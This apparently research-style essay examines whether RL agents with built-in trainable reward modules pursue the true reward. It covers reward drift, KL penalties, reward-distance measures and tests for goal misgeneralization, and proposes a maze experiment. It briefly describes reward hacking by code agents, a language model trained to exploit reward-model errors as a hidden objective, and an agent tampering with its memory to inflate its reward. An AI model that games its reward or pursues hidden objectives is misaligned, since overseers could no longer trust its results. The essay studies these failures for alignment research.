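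Hubinger's proposal is in the favourable half of the table because the true reward still trains the whole network. Designers might reasonably want to add the built-in reward to the training signal, for example because the true reward is sparse, but this would move the proposal out of that half. Meta-gradient methods such as LIRPG also do this, but they still evaluate each change to η by the true return.

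### Learning speeds and penalties on policy change

Designers can also make the reward learn more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to adapt to each version of the reward before it changes. Another common method is to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually by subtracting from its reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the two policies.

In the two-number example, a penalty of (λ/2)θ² has a similar effect. If the reward's training opposes the policy and both step sizes are 0.1, a penalty with λ = 0.05 is too weak to stop the spiral, which grows about 3.5-fold in 500 steps. If η's step size drops to 0.01, the same penalty shrinks the spiral to a little over a third of its original size in the same number of steps. The spiral in this example dies out whenever λ is greater than η's step size, so a weaker penalty is enough when the reward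 learns more slowly.

When the policy and the reward are both trained to maximise the product, no penalty on the policy alone can stop the growth. With both step sizes at 0.1, a penalty weight of 1 cuts the growth from 10% to about 6% a step, and a weight of 10 cuts it to about 1%, but the two numbers still grow without limit. Updating η more slowly also only delays the growth. Stopping it requires a penalty on η as well, such as one that anchors the reward parameters.

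A penalty on policy change can also miss reward drift. In the decoy maze example, an agent whose reward has drifted to (1.5, 0.5) still walks to the goal in every training maze. Its behaviour there barely changes, so the penalty stays small while the reward drifts.

In Batjargal and Tomuro's preliminary runs, with a fairly strong weight on the extra tasks and a weak KL penalty, the divergence reached 0.0941 after three rounds. Cutting the weight to less than a third and doubling the penalty brought it down to 0.0136. In the main experiment, they lowered the weight and raised the penalty further, yet the divergence reached 0.0822 by the fifth round, with more training problems. The stricter settings seem to have only delayed the change.

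The KL penalty can vary during training. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen reward model that scores answers on three learned dimensions. A monitor tracks how much of the variation between answers lies along each dimension. If one dimension starts to dominate, the software reduces its weight and strengthens the KL penalty, then reverses both changes once the balance returns.

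The monitor made little difference in the first pass through the data. By the fifth, switching it off reduced how often an automated judge preferred the policy's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, by 8.65 percentage points with a large reward model and 10.91 with a small one. Since the monitor changes the weights and the penalty together, the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. A monitor set to react to very small changes did worse than no monitor, because it blocked useful learning too. Umer and colleagues also warn that badly chosen settings could make the monitor itself oscillate, adding a new feedback loop to the one it is supposed to control.

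### Choosing a set-up and watching it

The safest arrangement is to train the policy on the true reward throughout, even if the built-in reward also contributes. The built-in reward can start with zero weight and gain weight once it has proved accurate. Wang and colleagues use a similar schedule for a language agent that assesses its own progress. They introduce a reward based on these assessments after an initial period and later phase it out, and they credit this schedule with keeping training stable. They also tried taking the rewards from a separate model trained beforehand to imitate the assessments, but the gains were unstable or did not last.

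The reward should have its own weights and a smaller step size than the policy. It is hard to say how much smaller, because none of these experiments varied only the two step sizes. A practical approach would be to start with η frozen, then unfreeze it with a step size perhaps a tenth of the policy's, and lower that step size further if the reward and policy start to oscillate.

Several measurements can show trouble before the policy fails completely, though each can also change for harmless reasons.

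| Warning sign | Example | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises while the true score on held-out tasks falls | Reward near 1.0 as MATH-500 accuracy dropped | A small test set |
| Rewards for different attempts become nearly equal | RENT and Intuitor | Nearly all the attempts are correct |
| Outputs become much longer or shorter | From 185 tokens to 86 over six rounds of code training | The policy has found a more efficient solution |
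| Behaviour moves quickly away from the original policy | KL divergence of 0.0822 against 0.0024 | The policy had a lot to learn |

The gap between training reward and held-out score is the most informative measure because it measures the failure directly. It can appear even when the reward comes from running code. Batjargal and Tomuro cite a 2026 study of self-improving code agents. In 73.8% of the study's attempts to speed up GPU programs, the agent's reward rose without a matching gain on held-out tests.

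Designers who have the true reward as code can run these checks with little effort. They can record both the true and built-in returns in every held-out maze and see whether the two still rise and fall together. If they no longer do, it is better to restore θ and η from the same checkpoint than to reset η alone. The planner may have adapted to the drifted reward by then, so restoring the original reward alone could make the agent behave worse.

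## Testing whether the agent pursues its built-in reward

Designers cannot tell from a fall in the true return alone whether the built-in reward has drifted while the agent faithfully pursues it, or is still an exact copy of the true reward that the agent ignores. Restoring η helps only in the first case. Testers therefore have to compare the built-in reward with the true one and, separately, find out whether the agent acts on it.

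### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A useful distance between reward functions has to ignore scaling and shaping, since neither changes the optimal policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed one called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which doesn't require training a policy. EPIC first strips out any shaping. Let m(s) be the average reward for taking a random action in state s and landing in a random next state, and let m̄ be the average of m over random states. The stripped reward is

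$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar{m}.$$

If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers R(s, a, s′) and m(s) by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The remaining terms do the same for s′ and remove any constant. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two stripped rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*, and turns it into a distance:

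$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping, and 1 for exact opposites.

If a reward depends only on the cell the agent enters, as in the decoy maze, m is the same for every state, so D depends only on how the two rewards correlate across cells. The true reward in the maze is η = (1, 0), where the two numbers are the weights for "goal" and "green". Suppose the coverage consists of ten equally likely cells. In training, one is the green goal and nine are plain. A wider test has a goal that isn't green, a green decoy and eight plain cells. In this test, η = (1.5, 0.5) gives 1.5 for the goal, 0.5 for the decoy and 0 for a plain cell, while the true reward gives 1, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.946, so the distance is 0.16.

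| Built-in η | Distance on training cells | Distance on the wider test |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.16 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.41 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Even a reward for greenness alone looks perfect on the training cells, so which cells are tested matters at least as much as the formula.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a simulated task in which a point has to get round a wall to a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from a random policy and 0.00005 on those from an expert, but 0.397 on those from a mixture of the two, which got round the wall and also strayed from the goal. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on average, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

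In another of their experiments, an adversarial method trained two rewards, each together with a policy. The policies scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as policies trained on the true reward. But new policies trained from scratch on the same two rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7, and both rewards had large EPIC distances from the true one. When a reward and a policy train together, a good score for the policy is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right.

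### When a small distance is not enough

EPIC assumes that episodes never end, which makes adding a constant to every reward harmless. On the small grid with the hole, adding 0.03 to every reward turns (1, −1, −0.01) into (1.03, −0.97, 0.02). The EPIC distance between the two reward functions is exactly 0, but the best policy is now to wander for ever. Designers can add a "finished" state whose reward is always 0 and include it in the coverage. With ten ordinary cells and one finished state, the distance rises only to about 0.01.

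Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on how much true return an agent can lose by following the wrong reward, but it doesn't help here. The bound is

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2\,D}{1-\gamma},$$

where ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the true reward and K is at least 1, and larger if the coverage neglects transitions that the optimal policies use. With γ = 0.99, the bound comes to about 7 at best. Returns on this grid lie between −1 and 1, so no policy could lose more than 2 anyway.

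*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticises EPIC on similar grounds and proposes a family of distances with tighter guarantees. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, so it can't be zero for the reward that makes the agent wander. It also bounds the worst-case loss from above and below. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and lost return was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD (a variant that takes the environment's transitions into account) and 0.856 for a STARC distance.

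STARC measures the distance between rewards within one environment. Two rewards can have a distance of zero in the training mazes but rank policies differently when the outcomes of actions change, so designers should recompute the distance for each test environment. Estimates from samples can also be rough. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when the true distance was 0. The estimate for the reversed reward was 1.71, so the estimates were still good enough to rank rewards.

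*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) addresses a different weakness of EPIC, which is that its averages run over many transitions while real data often contain only a few. A 10×10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The paper's distance, SRRD, adds further averages that make it more robust to missing transitions. Designers who have the true reward as code mostly don't need SRRD, because they can compute the reward for any transition, even one an agent couldn't make.

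In a maze small enough to solve exactly, a simpler check is also possible, which is to compute the best policy for the built-in reward and score it with the true reward. Gleave and colleagues explain why this can't replace measuring a distance between the two reward functions. If the true order of preference is A, B, C and the built-in order is A, C, B, the agent goes to A and the check finds no problem. But if A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which is the worst of the three under the true reward.

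All of these comparisons should use the module's output recorded while the whole network runs on real mazes, because η alone doesn't determine what gets rewarded. If a decoder reports "goal" whenever it detects green, the module can reward the agent for reaching decoys even though η stays at exactly (1, 0).

### A reward network that computed something else

A fitted reward network can match the true reward in training while using a completely different rule. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward network on a grid world where the goal was in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise. The network learned by regression on correctly labelled moves from an expert, and it matched the true reward closely.

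Michaud and colleagues then measured how sensitive the output was to each input pixel. The true rule needs the image from before the move, to find the goal, and the image from after it, to see whether the agent is there. The network's output depended almost entirely on the second image. They guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if not, since the agent hides the goal by standing on it. They tested this guess on images made by hand:

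| Image | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, with the agent on one | 1 | Negative |

Policies trained on this reward in a world with two goals did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. The output was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so the agent still did best by reaching a goal. Michaud and colleagues point out that this reward would fail if the world contained an object that deletes all the goals, because the agent would learn to go straight to it.

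Michaud and colleagues' method suits a built-in reward well. A map of the pixels that most affect the reward suggests what it depends on, and hand-made states can test that guess. But the reward's output can change without changing the agent's behaviour, as the world with two goals shows, so it makes sense to also compute a distance between reward functions. The paper suggests EPIC as a starting point for better tools.

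### Changing η

To find out whether the agent uses its built-in reward, testers can change only the reward weights η and see whether the agent's routes change as a planner's would. They should write down the expected route for each change before running the agent.

| Change to η | Agent that plans with the reward | Agent that works around it |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) to (10, 0) | Same route, perhaps with fewer random moves | Same route |
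| (1, 0) to (0, 1) | Goes to green decoys | Still goes to its old target |
| (1, 0) to (−1, 0) | Avoids the goal | Still goes to its old target |
| Weight on "blue" from 0 to 1 | Also goes to blue cells | Ignores blue cells |

The last change is probably the most informative. During training, "blue" has a fixed weight of zero in the formula, so nothing would teach a network that bypasses the module to respond to it. Anthropic's *auditing hidden objectives* uses a similar idea with a language model. The researchers used generated documents to teach the model that reward models make 52 errors, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. They then tested whether it also exploited the other five, which it would not be expected to do if it had only learned 47 habits.

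Reversing η is a more dramatic test but harder to interpret. A planner that has only worked with a positive reward at the goal may produce nonsense when that reward turns negative. If the agent starts to move at random, the test shows that its behaviour depends on the module's output, but not that it pursues the reward.

Comparing two agents with opposite settings can rule out preferences that have nothing to do with the reward. OpenAI trained one copy of a language model on documents in which graders reward Python list comprehensions and a fictional EU law requires for-loops, and a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. If both copies lean towards list comprehensions, that shared preference is a habit, and only the difference between the copies can come from what they learned about the grader and the law. In the maze, agents with η = (1, 0) and η = (0, 1) would serve the same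 purpose.

Testers also have to test the built-in rewards with the agent's own planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a value iteration network and its input rewards together to imitate a demonstrator in 14×14 grid worlds. For an optimal demonstrator, the pair predicted 72.4% of moves correctly after the walls had changed, the best result of any method they tried. But an ordinary optimal planner using the same rewards obtained only 2.6% of the possible return. The network had evidently learned to interpret the rewards differently from an ordinary planner. Such training does not rule out a planner that minimises −r, which behaves exactly like one that maximises r.

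When Shah and colleagues first trained the planner to imitate optimal agents on random maps and rewards, accuracy fell to 63.6%, but the inferred rewards earned 88.5% of the possible return. Hubinger's network would start with the reward instead of having to infer it, but training the planner on many different rewards at the start still seems a good way to make it use η as a reward in the ordinary sense, and should also make changes to η easier to interpret.

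### Removing the module

If changing η has no effect, testers can remove the module by replacing its output with its average output during training. Replacing it with zero could lower performance just because the other layers have rarely received that value. Testers should also remove other parts of the network of about the same size, for comparison.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the study of the Sokoban-playing network, shows why the comparison matters. The researchers identified 59 channels in the network's memory that seemed to hold its plans. Erasing what those channels had stored from earlier steps cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6 percentage points, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5. Because the first group was larger, the researchers repeated the test on a random 37 of the 59 planning channels, and the rate still fell by 41.3 points.

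A drop in performance shows that the network needs the module, but not that the agent pursues the reward. The module could just be a goal detector. A later layer might find the cell with the largest output and steer the agent to it, and would keep doing so if η₁ changed from 1 to 3 or if the goal became worth less than a nearby alternative. Testers can distinguish these cases by offering two rewarded cells at different distances. A planner with a discount of 0.9 should prefer a reward of 1 at two steps to a reward of 1.5 at ten steps (discounted values of 0.81 and 0.52), whereas an agent that seeks the largest output would go to the farther cell.

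If removing the reward module has little effect, the network probably has a way to choose actions without it. The network may still need the module in harder cases, so testers should use long, winding mazes as well as easy ones.

### Mazes where the two rewards disagree

The last step is to put the agent in environments where r and r′ lead to different choices. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* provides a good model in its maze experiments. In one, Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese that was always in the top-right corner, and it kept going to the corner after they moved the cheese. In the other, they trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents took the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. Leike's essay describes the objects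 in this second experiment differently.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. The mouse needed more variety, and kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. An agent that passes the test after such training may do so because of the variety rather than its built-in reward, so a test of that reward should train only on mazes where the cheese is in its usual location.

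Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found several ways the test with the line and the gem can mislead. Shrinking the screen for the agent made the line invisible about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They fixed this, simplified the mazes and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, and the agents had apparently learned to find the target through one colour channel or the other. Which channel an agent used could depend on the random seed alone.

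Ramanauskas and Şimşek also measured how often agents choose an object they fully prefer. When they replaced the second object with an invisible one, agents stepped on it by accident about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of trials already counts as a full preference. They also tracked episode length to distinguish agents with the wrong goal from agents that were lost. Trained agents took about 4 steps to reach an object, while random agents took about 96.

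An agent can contain a component that looks like its goal and still not follow it. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents had a value function, trained alongside the policy, that rated positions next to the end wall highest. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent walked straight through it all 114 times it got there. The policy doesn't use the value function to choose actions, so nothing kept the two in agreement. An agent can likewise fail to pursue a built-in reward if its network bypasses it.

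Taken together, the three tests narrow down what the agent is doing:

| Behaviour follows η | Removing the module | Choice when r and r′ disagree | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hurts | True goal | The agent plans with a reward that is right in these mazes |
| Yes | Hurts | Proxy | The reward, its inputs or a learned value function is wrong |
| No | No effect | True goal | The network learned the right goal elsewhere, at least for these mazes |
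| No | No effect | Proxy | The network learned a way around the module, and the wrong goal |
| No | Hurts | Either | The network uses the module for something else, such as finding the goal |
| Partly | Hurts in hard mazes | Varies | The module and a bypass both influence the choice |

An agent that learned the right goal outside its built-in reward would pass any ordinary performance test, but correcting η later would not correct its behaviour. An agent that follows a wrong built-in reward does worse in the test but is easier to repair.

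### Planning without a reward module

A network that bypasses its built-in reward module can still plan. The Sokoban network, with about 1.28 million parameters, had no built-in reward or planner. It learned by ordinary reinforcement learning from rewards of +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, −0.1 per step and +10 for solving the level. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examined every channel of the network's memory and found that many had a simple meaning. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will later move right.

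The study also found weights that carry a plan from one square to the next in the direction of the move, forming part of a transition model. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it, so the network can abandon a bad plan. To test their labels for the network's channels, the researchers changed the channels' values and checked whether the agent made the move they had chosen. This worked 86.3% of the time for the channels that hold plans for boxes and 99.7% of the time for those that hold only the next move. The second result provides very little evidence about goals, because those channels are so close to the output. For the same reason, a test of η should check whether changing the reward redirects the whole route, not just the next step.

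The network's values for competing paths behave somewhat like a value function, since stronger paths suppress weaker ones, but they don't include the −0.1 reward per step. In their slides for ICLR 2026, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call these values "sort of a value function" and the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer label is debatable because Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and the network represents its plans much more clearly than any score for them.

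Planning is thus no evidence that an agent uses its reward module, and any test needs a control network without one. The study also suggests how much work it takes to find a goal that the designers didn't build in. The network is small and plays one game, but 21 of the 96 channels still had no clear meaning after a channel-by-channel inspection.

### Questions the planner never asked

Rohin Shah's main objection to the 2019 proposal applies even to an agent that plans with an exact copy of the reward. A reward function determines the best behaviour in every possible situation, but a planner queries it only a limited number of times. The planner's behaviour is therefore consistent with every reward function that would have returned the same values for those queries.

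Shah's example takes any normal utility function U and defines U′ to be the same, except that the best outcomes are those where the agent hacks its memory and sets the reward variable to infinity. A planner that has never evaluated such an outcome would have received the same values from either function, so its plans could just as well be optimal for U′.

The argument is correct about the plans made so far, but a planner with a built-in reward can evaluate new ones. Suppose it considers a plan to tamper with its memory. If it predicts the resulting state and scores that state with its present formula, an exact copy of r assigns the same reward as r. If the agent isn't at the goal, tampering earns no reward. The planner uses U, which now scores the plan differently from U′.

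This defence depends on what the planner scores. A reward predictor like MuZero's learns to predict the readings the agent will receive, and those readings really would be enormous after tampering. A learned value function or policy network generalises from past outputs, and nothing guarantees that it will generalise as U would. Exact code doesn't help either if a decoder misdescribes the tampered state, or if r itself gives an absurd value for a state its programmers never considered. If η is trainable, the formula itself may have drifted on exactly the states that training didn't cover. Shah's conclusion that a built-in reward can't solve all of inner alignment therefore still holds, though the objection is weaker against a planner that keeps querying a fixed formula than against a network trained only on samples.

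Hubinger proposed a closely related experiment in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. The agent observes its reward and has a memory to track its total, and the experiment tests whether it learns to optimise that signal. Testers could then add a square that raises the displayed reward but not the true one. An agent that goes there is pursuing the displayed reward. The experiment doesn't test the 2019 proposal, because the agent can't use a displayed number to score states it has only imagined.

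### Looking for the uncertain cases

In the comments on the 2019 post, Hubinger suggested *relaxed* adversarial training as a fallback for designers who can't sample every uncertain point before deployment, while noting that it has problems of its own. Roughly, it involves searching for a description of situations in which the agent would behave badly, without having to construct one of them in full. A person or tool then has to judge from the description and the network's internals what the agent would do, which requires much better interpretability than anyone has for large networks.

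A built-in reward makes part of this easier because the designers have both r and R_η. They can train on the states where the two differ most, after allowing for scale and shaping, and can find those states by direct search rather than by guessing where the reward is uncertain. This still requires an environment, available before deployment, in which the two goals lead to different behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that without such an environment, their own method may need other assumptions.

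Bad behaviour is also harder to search for than bad rewards. R_η can match r everywhere the designers look while the network uses a bypass that fails only in some rare kind of maze. Leike's *What is inner alignment?* proposes continuing after deployment by detecting when the situations change, checking that the reward is still reliable, and retraining the agent on the new situations. Retraining is straightforward with reward code. But the agent makes its first attempts in a new situation before it can be corrected, so Leike adds that high-stakes settings also need safe exploration.

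### The smallest experiment that would count

No published experiment seems to have put trainable copies of a known reward into a network and tested whether the network pursues them. A modest version is within reach of a single researcher. The training mazes would be like those in the decoy example, with the goal always green and nothing else green, so that training cannot separate the two features. The formula would start at η = (1, 0), with an extra weight for "blue" fixed at zero. The experiment needs six groups of agents, all trained on the true reward:

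1. an ordinary network with no reward module
2. the same network with copies of a module whose η is random and fixed
3. the network with exact, frozen copies of the reward
4. the network with exact copies that training can change from the start
5. the network with exact copies that training can change only after a frozen period
6. a value iteration network that starts from the same formula and has no bypass

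The random module shows whether any benefit comes only from the extra computation. The value iteration network is a way to check the tests, because if changing η doesn't redirect even that agent, the test is probably faulty. All copies should share one η, and the researcher should record both η and what the layers feed into the module.

After training, each agent would choose between a goal that isn't green and a green decoy in unfamiliar mazes, at equal distances and in random positions. The researcher would then change η, turn on the weight for blue, and remove the module. They would also compute the distance between the module's output and the true reward in both kinds of maze.

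The random seed alone can change an agent's preference, so each group needs many agents. If the share of trials in which an agent picks the goal has a standard deviation of 0.3 between agents, which is only a guess, about 36 agents per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between two groups' averages. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained an agent in their simplified maze in about 40 minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, training 216 agents, enough for six groups of 36, would take 144 hours.

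The results would favour Hubinger's idea if agents with exact copies of the reward chose the goal more often than agents with no module or a random one, and if changing η changed where they went. If only the value iteration network passed, that would suggest that an agent needs a planner as well as a copy of the reward. If the frozen copies did as well as the trainable ones, there would be little reason to let training change η.
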